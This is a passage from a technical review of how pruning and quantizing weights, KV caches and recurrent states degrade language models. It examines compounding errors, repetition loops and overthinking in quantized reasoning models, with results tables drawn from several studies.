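| Arithmetic only | 14 | 23 | 15 | 162 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| Format or extraction | 18 | 6 | 19 | 42 |

After pruning, errors of reasoning alone became more than six times as common per problem. Arithmetic errors grew about twelvefold but still affected fewer than half as many problems. Shrestha and colleagues emphasize that reasoning errors barely changed while errors of arithmetic alone rose by 64%, but those figures are shares of the errors and understate the damage to reasoning. A reasoning error could come from a lost skill or from a model misled by its own earlier text, so the classification can't show how much compounding contributed.

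### What retraining restores

After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a quarter of its layers and was retrained on the unpruned model's answers, it kept 90.3% of its original performance across seven multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% across four written ones. Guessing explains part of this gap, since random guessing would score about 32% on average on the multiple-choice tests. Counting only performance above that level, the model kept about 84% of its original multiple-choice performance.

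Results also differed greatly among the written tests. The retrained Qwen model kept 86% of its score for summarizing news articles but only 33% on GSM8K, although it wrote one token at a time in both. The summaries are short, so this could still fit compounding. But when the Llama model lost its last eight layers instead, it kept 63% of its GSM8K score and 3% of its summarization score. If the loss depended only on answer length, the model would have kept more of its summarization score than of its GSM8K score.

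Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K itself to give the pruned models a better chance of recovering. They had the unpruned models generate eight answers to every training problem, and trained the pruned models on about 54,000 of these answers.

| | Unpruned GSM8K accuracy | Best accuracy after retraining | Share of training answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
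| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 42.6% |

Before this training, the pruned Qwen and Llama models had scored 2.1% and 0.9%, so they regained a lot. Bad training answers can't explain why these two models still scored well below the originals, though such answers may have limited Mistral's recovery. Mistral's 11.3% isn't the most a pruned version can score, because reinforcement learning brought a version with seven layers removed instead of eight to 28.5%.

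Increasing the amount of general training data didn't close the gap. With about ten times as much, the Qwen model's GSM8K retention rose from 33% to 54%, but its average across the four written tests rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%, because its scores on summarization and one of the programming tests fell.

Compounding could still be to blame, because the supervised retraining used teacher forcing. It trained the pruned models to continue the unpruned models' text, not their own. If their main problem was what they did after a mistake, this training may not have addressed it.

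### Loops

Repetition is the clearest case of a model's own output making its later output worse. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had Llama models continue Wikipedia passages and counted the texts in which a repeated phrase took up a large share of the output. With greedy decoding, 26.6% of the unpruned model's texts were repetitive, compared with 63.7% after the researchers removed layers and retrained the model. Sampling produced fewer repetitive texts, but the share still rose from 5.9% to 15.4% after pruning and retraining.

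A long loop requires the model to enter it and then stay in it. Lee and colleagues express this as

P(repetitive text) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

where R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for another step, and ℓ is the number of consecutive steps that make a text count as repetitive. If ℓ is 50, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the second factor from 61% to 0.5%. Pruning can raise ρ by suppressing the plausible alternatives that would lead out of the loop.

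They also replaced the first two tokens of each loop in the unpruned model's texts with other likely tokens, then had the model continue from there. With greedy decoding, the share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Rerunning greedy decoding without the replacements would normally have produced the same loops, so the replacements caused the drop. It is unclear whether they would work as well on a pruned model.

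Pruned models can also loop during long reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even very few layers can wipe out the benefit of longer reasoning, while performance on knowledge tests stays stable. The pruned models got caught in loops and checked their own work less.

But loops don't account for all the failures. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time, Qwen and Llama mostly still wrote fluently after the removals that hurt their maths and programming most. By contrast, removing layer 24 made Mistral much more repetitive, but its scores didn't fall correspondingly because it gave a valid answer before rambling.

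### Answers that slip a few places

Wen and colleagues found that their pruned models often recognized answers they could no longer write. They tested three levels of access to an answer: unaided writing ("spontaneous generation"), multiple choice ("prompted recognition"), and "reachability", meaning whether the right answer appears anywhere in ten sampled answers or in five found by beam search, a method that extends several promising texts at once.

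They measure the gap between writing and multiple choice as

Δ = d_written − d_choice

where each d is the relative fall in accuracy after pruning. For Qwen3-8B with half its weights removed, Δ was 0.14 on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 0.16 on another. It was also positive for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. Of the questions these two models had originally got right in both formats, 38.7% and 49.6% became right only as multiple choice, compared with 28.1% for Qwen3-8B.

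Pruning lowered Qwen3-8B's greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning had erased the answers. The pruned model is still less useful than the original, since a user would have to know which sample to trust.

Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced the accuracy gap between the original and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. An example about a different question can't restore a missing answer to the model, though it may show what kind of answer the test expects.

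Multiple choice does help by supplying the answer. In a separate check, a model that had to write its answer scored 46.9% without candidates and 75.8% when the right answer was among the candidates. It scored 42.2% when it saw three wrong candidates, so seeing the format of an answer was not enough to raise the score.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a ruined model look partly intact, because guesses earn points. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to an average of 2.79 bits without any repair. The rounded model scored zero on all five written tests but 34.9% across nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 46.1% before rounding. Guessing would earn roughly 34.9%, even though that is three quarters of the original score. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the model scored 24.8%, and guessing would earn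 25%.

These results come from different kinds of damage. Wen and colleagues removed individual weights and tested answers a few words long, where the right word often ranked just below the top. Shrestha and colleagues removed whole layers and tested calculation. Their single-digit test counts only the top-ranked digit, so it doesn't show whether the right digit fell far down the ranking or only to second place. Greedy decoding gets the sum wrong in both cases.

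### Does the damage grow with length?

The best evidence for compounding comes from quantized models. Chen and colleagues repaired six heavily quantized Qwen3 models by teacher forcing and compared them with the originals. On average, the repaired models kept 86% of the originals' multiple-choice performance. They kept 56% on GSM8K and 59% on MBPP, where the originals wrote about 130 tokens per answer. They kept 27% on MATH-500, at about 410 tokens per answer, and 16% on a set of competition problems, at about 3,200.

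Longer answers usually come from harder problems, so difficulty could produce the same pattern. But results were similar on GSM8K and MBPP, which test different skills with answers of about the same length, and this suggests that length is a factor. Training on the model's own text also beat the same number of teacher-forced steps in all 16 comparisons, as we would expect if errors compound. However, that training also rewarded right answers, which the teacher-forced training did not.

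But lost ability can also hurt longer answers more, even if no error makes the next one more likely. Suppose each step of a problem succeeds 96% of the time in the original model and 74% in the pruned one, as in the single-digit test after retraining. If every step has to be right, the pruned model keeps 77% of the original's success rate on one-step problems, 46% on three-step problems and 7% on ten-step problems. This is LeCun's formula with a larger error rate, so a fall in retention with length doesn't show that the model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

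### Reference text against the model's own

When a model can no longer do arithmetic after layers are removed, the best-supported explanation is that it has lost the ability, because accuracy collapses on the first token, before earlier errors could compound. On short factual answers, the help that multiple-choice options provide explains more of the gap between choosing an answer and writing one. In longer texts, repetition loops show that feedback from the model's own output causes some of the damage, but how much it adds in an ordinary failed solution is still unknown.

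Researchers could test whether compounding is to blame by having the pruned and unpruned models predict every next token of two answers, the first written by the unpruned model and the second by the pruned one. Both models would read the same words before each prediction, unlike in the step-by-step comparison by He and colleagues.

If compounding causes the failure, the original and pruned models' predictions should stay close throughout the reference text but diverge as the pruned model's own answer gets longer. If pruning has destroyed an ability, their predictions should already differ on the reference text, especially at tokens that require that ability, such as the result of a sum. If the main problem is that correct answers have dropped a few ranks, the right token should rank just below the top where the answer begins, and showing the model the answer options should return it to the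 top.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Felicio used reference text to score 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, including copies with layers removed, but deliberately left out how changed token choices affect later text. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) used the same method on a Qwen3-8B model quantized to 5.7 bits per weight, which matched the original on 96.1% to 99.6% of tokens, depending on the prompt.

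*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) comes closest to the full comparison, although it studies a small model trained to imitate a larger one rather than a pruned model. It sums the KL divergence between the two models along reference answers and along the small model's own answers, and reports that the gap between the two sums widens with length. This would show that errors compound only if the difference at each position also grew, because a constant difference would widen the gap too.

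Average agreement could also be misleading. If a 150-token solution contains three one-token results and the pruned model gets all three wrong, it can still agree with the reference on 98% of tokens. The reference text supplies each correct result before the next step, which makes the rest of the solution easier to predict. Researchers would need to score the decisive tokens separately.

When a pruned model gets stuck in a loop, the unpruned model may agree with it more as the answer gets worse. Once a text has repeated "your and" ten times, the unpruned model will probably expect another "your" too. Swapping the models halfway through an answer would avoid this problem. If the pruned model can finish a solution that the unpruned model began but not one it began itself, its own earlier text is the likely cause of the failure. If it gets the next sum wrong even after a perfect start, it has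 probably lost the ability to do the sum.

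## Why do quantized reasoning models write more and get less right?

Rounding a reasoning model's weights to four bits usually does little harm, but at three bits or fewer the model often writes more and gives fewer right answers. In many of these failures, the model reaches the right answer but keeps checking and ends with a different answer or none at all.

### Rounding weights to a grid

Weight quantization moves every weight to a nearby point on a grid. Four bits allow 16 points, three bits 8, and two bits only 4. In the common scheme, each group of 128 weights has its own grid:

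ŵ = s(q − z)

Here ŵ is the rounded weight, s is the distance between grid points, z is an offset, and q is the whole number the computer stores.

If the weights in a group range from −0.8 to 1.2, the grid points are 0.13 apart with four bits and 0.29 apart with three. The variance of the rounding error is about s²/12, where s is the spacing between grid points, so going from four bits to three makes the variance about 4.6 times as large.

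Quantization methods limit the effect of rounding in different ways. GPTQ chooses rounded weights that together change each layer's output as little as possible on sample text. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most to the output, then rescales them before rounding to reduce their error. Extreme values widen the range the grid must cover and leave few points for everything else, so FlatQuant transforms the numbers to make them more even. It quantizes the KV cache and the numbers passing between layers as well as the weights.

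### Five models, three methods

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, applied these methods to five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They tested the models on three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME), one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and one of programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The table shows how the smallest model did on MATH-500.

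| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision (BF16) | 85.6% | 5,156 |
| FlatQuant, 8 bits | 84.8% | 5,008 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 83.0% | 6,321 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 82.8% | 6,192 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 71.6% | 6,813 |
| FlatQuant, 4 bits | 66.4% | 8,041 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 47.0% | 23,444 |

Eight-bit quantization changed almost nothing. Four-bit weights lowered this small model's score by two or three points and made its reasoning about a fifth longer. With three-bit AWQ, the model wrote 4.5 times as much and got barely half as many problems right.

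Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on samples of mathematical reasoning and AWQ on general text, so their comparison isn't quite fair to AWQ, which looks much worse at three bits.

The larger models coped better with three-bit AWQ. These are averages over all five tests:

| | Accuracy at full precision | Accuracy with 3-bit AWQ | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5% | 29.0% | +149% |
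| Qwen 7B | 63.5% | 57.3% | +23% |
| Llama 8B | 61.3% | 46.8% | +5% |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7% | 66.7% | +14% |
| QwQ 32B | 79.0% | 72.9% | +6% |

Across 28 combinations of model and quantization setting, the change in accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.73 with the change in length. The accompanying Meta AI blog post, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, calls this correlation "suggestive but not diagnostic", because longer reasoning could be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause.

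Extra length was not the main reason two of the models lost accuracy. The Llama model lost 14.5 points while its reasoning grew by only 5%. With three-bit GPTQ, the 14B model lost 5.3 points and wrote slightly less than before.

### Right answers that the model abandoned

One MATH-500 problem is to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The full-precision 1.5B model solved it in about 1,100 tokens. The three-bit AWQ version also worked out the right answer, 255, but then wrote "Wait, but maybe", raised the possibility that "eight-digit" meant something else, and never gave a final answer.

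To see how common this is, Lotfi and colleagues sorted the 1.5B model's wrong answers on the 500 problems into four types. They labelled some by hand, checked that GPT-5's labels matched theirs more than 95% of the time, and had it label the rest. They counted a failure as overthinking if the right answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning but the model didn't commit to it. The other types were logical errors, arithmetic errors, and a mixed group that included badly formatted answers.

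| | Wrong answers | Overthinking | Other errors | Overthinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 | 53 | 26% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 142 | 39 | 103 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4 bits | 168 | 64 | 104 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 265 | 139 | 126 | 52% |

Under three-bit AWQ, overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 additional errors. Under GPTQ, overthinking errors grew in proportion to the other errors, so three-bit weights do not always shift errors towards overthinking.

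If both models had stopped at the right answer whenever they reached it, the full-precision model would have scored 89.4% and the AWQ model 74.8%, narrowing the gap from 38.6 points to 14.6. That is probably the most that better stopping could achieve, because the definition of overthinking is broad. A model that tries six answers counts as overthinking if one of them was right, even if nothing in its reasoning favoured that one. Longer reasoning contains more attempts, so some of the increase may come from lucky guesses.

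Wrong answers also tend to be longer without quantization. When the full-precision Qwen3-8B answered GSM8K problems in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, its reasoning averaged 4,564 tokens for wrong answers and 1,893 for right ones. The ratio was about the same at four bits. Hard problems probably explain much of this, since models write more on them and get them wrong more often. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes overthinking as a general tendency of reasoning models, whose accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls.

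### Why "wait" suffers and "7" doesn't

Lotfi and colleagues then looked for the tokens where quantization makes the most difference. They ran the full-precision and three-bit AWQ versions of the 1.5B model on the same text and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at every position. For each token, they averaged the divergence over the positions where the quantized model had chosen it.

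Average divergence was highest for tokens such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", along with ordinary words such as "The" and "using". It was lowest for digits, brackets and mathematical symbols. The divergence at a position had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full-precision model's next-token entropy there.

The variance formula for KL divergence predicts roughly this pattern even if quantization disturbs all logits equally, since the next digit in a calculation is usually near-certain. At the start of a sentence, the model could continue the calculation, check it or try another approach, and "Wait" is often among the options. In the 1.5B and 32B models, hesitation words were among the top 20 candidates two to four times as often at high-entropy positions as elsewhere.

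Noise may make the model hesitate more because it tends to raise the average probability of unlikely tokens such as "Wait", even when it lowers their logits as often as it raises them. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 1%, and noise raises or lowers its logit by 1 with equal chance. The probability becomes either 2.7% or 0.4%, which averages about 1.5%, or roughly 50% more than before. If the probability started at 50%, the two effects would cancel exactly.

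A small increase in how often the model reopens a question can also lengthen its reasoning a great deal. If it does so with probability h each time it reaches an answer, it goes through h/(1 − h) extra rounds on average. That is one extra round when h is 50%, four at 80%, and nine at 90%.

In these results, the noise barely affects most tokens, and the tokens it does affect often aren't mistakes. This differs from the simple picture in which every token carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. "Wait", for example, sometimes leads the model to catch an error. It does harm when it leads the model away from a right answer, or into checks that never end. The noise also changes the length of an answer, which LeCun's formula takes as given.

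Quantization changes a model's confident token choices less often than its uncertain ones, but more quantization noise increases the rate of change most, in relative terms, for the confident choices. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* compared two 4-bit grids on Llama-3.1-8B, one of them coarser because it was centred on zero even when the weights weren't. The coarser grid changed the top token more often at every level of entropy, and the relative increase was largest, up to threefold, where the original model had been most confident.

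### Penalizing hesitation

If hesitation words cause the overthinking, making them less likely should help. Lotfi and colleagues made a list of 50 such words and subtracted a fixed penalty λ from their logits at every step:

z′(v) = z(v) − λ if v is on the list, and z(v) otherwise

With λ = 1, the probability of "Wait" drops from 50% to 27% if no other listed word is a likely next token. A 99% probability drops only to 97%, so the model can still write "Wait" where it was already very likely to.

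On the 1.5B model, the penalty shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23%, depending on its strength, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. These figures are averages over six quantization settings and all five tests. The biggest improvement came with three-bit AWQ on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, recovering a little over a third of the accuracy lost to quantization. Average length fell from 23,400 tokens to 12,900. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, while other errors rose from 126 to 136.

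The accuracy gains may be somewhat inflated, because Lotfi and colleagues tried eight strengths on the test questions and reported the best result for each setting. If the strengths differed only by chance, the best of eight scores would exceed their average by about 1.4 standard deviations, or about 2.4 points for three-bit AWQ on the 1.5B model. The average gain for that model was 6.2 points, well above this, but many of the other gains are between zero and three points and could be luck. The shorter reasoning doesn't have this problem, since every strength produced it.

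They also penalized three other lists of 50 tokens:

- Random tokens: almost no effect. This is a weak control, because the list includes words like "goalie" that a model would hardly ever write in a maths solution.
- Tokens with the highest divergence: shorter reasoning at low strengths, but lower accuracy at high ones. The list includes "So" and "Therefore", which help a model reach a conclusion.
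- Tokens with the lowest divergence: reasoning up to 41% longer and accuracy up to 9.5 points lower.

Lotfi and colleagues take the last result as evidence that mathematical tokens aren't the source of the damage. But the list also contains the marker that ends the reasoning, the marker that ends the whole text, and "boxed", the command that introduces the final answer. Penalizing those tokens would make any model write more, quantized or not.

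Reversing the penalty is a more convincing check. Raising the logits of the hesitation words lengthened the reasoning by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points, while raising the logits of random tokens had little effect.

The experiments show that quantization causes the loss of accuracy, because nothing else about the model changed. They also show that hesitation words affect how long the model reasons and, in the worst case, reduce its accuracy, because changing only their logits changed both. The evidence linking these two findings is still correlational. Nobody has shown that noise at uncertain positions produces the extra hesitation. Penalizing hesitation words doesn't show this, since it also shortened the reasoning of the full-precision models by 6% to 10%. A direct test would let the full-precision model choose the tokens at uncertain positions and the quantized model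 choose all the others. If this restored most of the lost accuracy, the noise at those positions would be the cause of the loss.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) describes a rougher version of this test on Qwen3 models with two-bit weights. The full-precision model wrote a short plan, and the two-bit model then used it to solve the problem. On MATH-500, this raised the 32B model's accuracy from 65.0% to 80.6%. It made almost no difference on three commonsense tests where the two-bit model made more mistakes than the original but finished its reasoning normally. A plan may contain part of the solution, so the gain may not come only from steadier reasoning. Still, the two-bit model could clearly solve many more problems with a plan than when it had to find its own approach.

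### Do length limits explain the lost answers?

A quantized model that writes more may also lose answers by hitting a test's length limit, as happened in some of the rounding experiments. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one model left 59% of its answers incomplete and had an accuracy of 52% with a limit of 256 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same model left only 3% incomplete and had an accuracy of 92%.

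Raising the token limit seems to help quantized models much less. Lotfi and colleagues don't state their limit, but it must have been higher than 38,800 tokens, the average their three-bit AWQ model used on LiveCodeBench. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the same 1.5B model with three-bit AWQ and a limit of 32,768 tokens in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*. It scored 48.8% on MATH-500, against 47.0% with Lotfi and colleagues' higher limit.

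Alimaskina and colleagues varied the token limit. On GPQA-Diamond, the full-precision Qwen3-32B became more accurate as the limit rose from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The two-bit version wrote much more but hardly improved, and a growing share of its text came after its first answer.

On MATH-500, the two-bit 8B model hit the 32,000-token limit in 93% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 17.2%. About 90% of its answers contained loops, so a higher limit would probably have produced longer loops. The two-bit 32B model lost 28 points of accuracy but hit the limit in only 13% of its answers. Even if all of those answers would otherwise have been right, the limit could explain less than half of the loss.

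The same pattern can occur without quantization. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) studied versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained with reinforcement learning and found that most answers longer than 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000.

Stopping a looping model early works better than letting it generate more tokens. Alimaskina and colleagues stopped the model when the same 20-token sequence had appeared at least four times in the last 1,024 tokens. They counted the model's answer if it had already given one, and otherwise had the full-precision model restart the problem. The 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 17.2% to 74.2%, though this includes an unknown number of problems that the full-precision model solved.

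Some losses involve neither limits nor loops. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the two-bit 32B model lost 11 points although it finished its reasoning 98% of the time, so it probably just became worse at the task.

### Longer without being worse

Several studies find that mild quantization does little or no harm. Liu and colleagues tested distilled reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, as well as QwQ-32B. With the best method, four-bit weights lowered the 1.5B model's score by 1.4 points and the 32B model's by 0.8, and did not lengthen the reasoning. Three-bit weights lowered the 1.5B model's score by more than 10 points and the 32B model's by about 3, and made the reasoning longer, especially in the small models.

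*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* tested Qwen3-8B three times on each of 1,319 GSM8K problems and found that its reasoning was 3% longer at four bits than at full precision, at 2,111 tokens compared with 2,051. Accuracy was 94.6% at four bits and 94.1% at full precision. The reasoning was also about 3% longer on problems that both versions solved every time, so a model can write more without becoming less accurate.

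Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found a larger gap between the increase in length and the loss of accuracy. With three-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-30B wrote 19% more on average across six reasoning tests, while its accuracy went from 74.8% to 74.7%. With three-bit AWQ, the reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600 on the programming test MBPP, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. Most of these tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points on any one of them mean little.

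Even when the answers are right, extra length uses up the time that quantization is supposed to save. On one set of reasoning problems, the four-bit Qwen3-4B produced each token faster than the full-precision version but took longer overall, at 292 seconds compared with 285.

Lian and colleagues also tried a more common remedy, a penalty on every token already in the text. It shortened the reasoning but often lowered accuracy. The penalty also falls on digits and symbols, which recur constantly in calculations, and this may be why it did more harm than a penalty on hesitation words alone.

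The choice of sample text made a much bigger difference. When they rounded Qwen3-4B to three bits with GPTQ, using Wikipedia text as the sample, the model averaged 28% accuracy and 30,000 tokens of reasoning. When they used the model's own mathematical reasoning instead, it averaged 65% and 12,000 tokens. Both versions used three bits per weight, so the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of the damage. The result suggests that some of the gap between AWQ and GPTQ in Lotfi and colleagues' experiments came from the sample text, although Liu and colleagues found AWQ less sensitive to that choice.

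Training the model to work with rounded weights did slightly better still, reaching 68% with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 tokens for the full-precision model. For small models, it may be better to use more bits in the first place. *Not All Bits Are Equal* reports that reasoning models smaller than about 4 billion 8-bit weights gain more accuracy from using memory for more weights or more precise ones than for longer reasoning, and that larger models gain more from longer reasoning.

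## What happens when the noise is in the stored context?

In an answer of 12,000 tokens, each layer reads its KV-cache entry for the thousandth token about 11,000 more times, so one wrong number there can cause errors repeatedly. Errors also spread from old entries to new ones, because a layer that reads faulty entries produces slightly wrong output, and the layer above computes the new token's keys and values from that output.

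Engineers shrink the cache in two main ways. They can store every entry at lower precision, which adds a small error to each, or they can discard the entries for some tokens, which leaves the other entries unchanged but loses any fact that only the discarded ones held.

### Damage without a changed word

Tests of cache quantization usually process a long text at full precision and then round the finished cache, so no entry inherits an error from an earlier one. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "pseudo-decode" test that is closer to how a model generates text. The test feeds the model a fixed text in blocks and rounds each block's cache entries before the model uses them to process the next block. Later entries can therefore inherit errors from earlier ones, but the fixed text rules out any effect from changed tokens.

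Muller and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-4B with KIVI, a well-known method for rounding the cache to two bits, and with their own method, KVarN. They compared the attention layers' outputs with those of the full-precision model. Errors accumulated as the text got longer, and KVarN's advantage over KIVI grew. Cache errors can therefore build up even if the text never changes, though this test measures attention outputs rather than answer quality.

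The number of layers limits how many times an error can be passed from token to token. The keys and values in a layer depend only on the layers below it, so an error in one token's entries can reach a later token's only by moving up at least one layer. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so an error can be passed on fewer than 36 times, however long the text is, unless it changes a token and re-enters at the bottom of the network. Muller and colleagues warn that some errors could compound exponentially in the worst case, but with a fixed text the growth would be exponential in the number of layers, not tokens.

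### Wrong length or wrong direction

A key is a vector, and rounding can change its length, its direction or both. If K is the original key, K′ the rounded one and θ the angle between them, the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

‖K − K′‖² = (‖K‖ − ‖K′‖)² + 2‖K‖‖K′‖(1 − cos θ)

The first part is the magnitude error, and the second is the directional error. Suppose a key has length 10. Stretching it to 12 gives a squared error of 4, all of it in magnitude. Turning it by about 11.5 degrees without changing its length also gives a squared error of 4.

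An error in a stored key's length can affect attention differently from an error in its direction. The attention score is proportional to the dot product of query and key, so stretching a key by 20% multiplies its score by 1.2 for every query. A score of 5 becomes 6, which makes the token's weight before normalization 2.7 times as large. The token's weight is inflated again whenever a later query matches the key. A change of direction raises the score for some queries and lowers it for others, so its effects are more likely to cancel over many steps.

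Muller and colleagues found that the largest errors in the keys were mostly errors of magnitude. To see which errors mattered, they restored some of the rounded numbers to full precision. Restoring the worst 5% reduced the KL divergence of the model's predictions more than restoring the other 95%, although the other 95% contained more of the total squared error. A method that minimizes the average error can therefore leave in place the errors that most affect the model's predictions.

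A large error in a stored token does little harm if later queries hardly attend to that token. In *TriAxialKV*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded small groups of tokens to two bits, one group at a time, in requests where a model calls outside tools. The distortion was more than 100 times as large for tokens from the current turn of the conversation as for the oldest tokens.

KVarN targets the magnitude errors. It rotates each key to spread large values across the vector, then evens out the variance across channels and tokens. This requires storing an extra scale for each token, but the cache still averages only 2.3 bits per number.

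### What two bits cost

The table shows the average percent accuracy and output length over three runs, with the standard deviation of accuracy across runs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a reasoning model with 14 billion weights.

| | Qwen3-4B, AIME'24 | Tokens | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, HumanEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 61.1 ± 3.1 | 12,477 | 88.9 ± 1.0 | 3,015 |
| KIVI, 2.3 bits | 55.5 ± 6.9 | 12,794 | 74.6 ± 2.4 | 4,929 |
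| KVQuant, 2.4 bits | 40.0 ± 3.3 | 14,794 | 85.6 ± 1.3 | 4,017 |
| KVarN, 2.3 bits | 60.0 ± 1.1 | 12,408 | 88.2 ± 0.4 | 3,220 |

Three runs on the 30 AIME problems give 90 answers, so KIVI got five fewer right than full precision and KVarN got one fewer. Chance could explain KIVI's loss, given the spread of 6.9 points between its runs, but it can't plausibly explain KVQuant's loss of 19 answers. KVQuant's answers also averaged close to the limit of 16,384 tokens, so some were probably cut off.

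On HumanEval the ranking of KIVI and KVQuant reverses. With KIVI, the score fell 14 points and outputs were 63% longer, much like the results for the reasoning models with heavily rounded weights. A method's result on one model and test is a poor guide to its results on others.

The larger MATH-500 test gives a more precise comparison. Qwen3-4B scored 82.6% at full precision, 77.8% with KIVI and 79.2% with KVarN, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. KVarN's 3.4-point loss is therefore real, and it scored only 0.3 points higher than QuaRot, which rotates the numbers but doesn't normalize them. Muller and colleagues call their compressed cache nearly lossless, which fits the Phi model (84.9% at full precision, 84.8% with KVarN) better than Qwen. They all work at Huawei and ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

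### A memory that the model rewrites at every step

Some recent models replace many of their attention layers with layers that have no growing cache. These layers keep a matrix of fixed size, called a recurrent state, which works like a lookup table from keys to values. For each new token, the layer looks up what the state currently returns for that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes a correction. The update has the form

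S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + B_t

where S_t is the state after token t, A_t determines how much of the old state survives, and B_t adds the new information.

A quantized KV cache usually rounds each entry once. A quantized recurrent state needs rounding again after every token, because every token changes it. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, show that, with the layer's inputs held fixed, the error E in the state follows

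E_t = A_t E_(t−1) + ε_t

where ε_t is the new rounding error. Under normal conditions, A_t can't enlarge an error, so old errors don't grow on their own. They pile up because new ones keep arriving before the old ones have faded. Suppose each step keeps 99% of the old error and adds a new error of size 1 in a random direction. The total then levels off at about 7. If each step keeps 99.9%, it levels off at about 22. Yao and colleagues found the same tendency in Qwen3.8-27B, where the parts of the state with the longest memory accumulated the most error (a rank correlation of 0.80).

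Unlike errors in a KV cache, these errors can pass from token to token within the same layer, so the number of layers doesn't limit how many steps they can propagate. Yao and colleagues measured the effect by having the model predict a fixed text of 6,144 tokens, rounding the state to six bits after each one. Over the first 256 predictions, the probability Qwen3.8-27B gave the actual next token was, on geometric average, about 10% lower with rounding than at full precision. Over the last 256, it was about an eighth of the full-precision value. Both versions read the same text, so changed tokens can't explain the decline. This is strong evidence that numerical error alone can accumulate with length.

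When a model reads its own damaged state, the feedback can remove errors as well as spread them. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues introduced one rounding error and followed it for 7,936 steps. Normally, the layer looks up a wrong value and partly corrects it in the next write. When they computed the correction from an error-free copy of the state instead, the total squared error in the output was 27 times as large.

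When models wrote their own answers, accuracy fell most on the tests with the longest answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for Kimi-Linear, a model with 48 billion weights, when every number in the state is stored with the same number of bits. EvalPlus is a programming test, and HMMT is a maths competition for students.

| | Usual length (tokens) | Full precision | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | Length at 4 bits |
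|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 1,100 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 46.9 | 15,860 |
| MATH-500 | 4,170 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 45.8 | 37,730 |
| AIME 2026 | 18,890 | 68.3 | 51.9 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 63,400 |
| HMMT 2026 | 33,640 | 45.1 | 35.6 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 64,220 |

At four bits, the model wrote about 63,000 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved none of them. A higher limit would probably not have helped much, because the four-bit model also lost half its accuracy on MATH-500, where its average answer was well below the limit. The tests with longer answers are also harder, so using the table alone, we can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. But the results on fixed text give an independent reason to think length matters.

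Yao and colleagues' method gives more bits to the parts of the state where errors last longest, and scales rows and columns separately. With about 6.3 bits per number, Kimi-Linear averaged 61.5% over seven long tests, the same as at full precision, and wrote answers of about the same length. With uniform six-bit storage, it averaged 45.7%. The four-bit version of the method is less reliable, matching full precision on Qwen3.8-27B but losing 16 points on another Qwen model.

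### Deleting what a later step may need

Suppose a program deletes some cache entries, and a query would have given them a share A of its attention. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one, and the attention output changes by

A × (average value of the kept entries − average value of the deleted entries)

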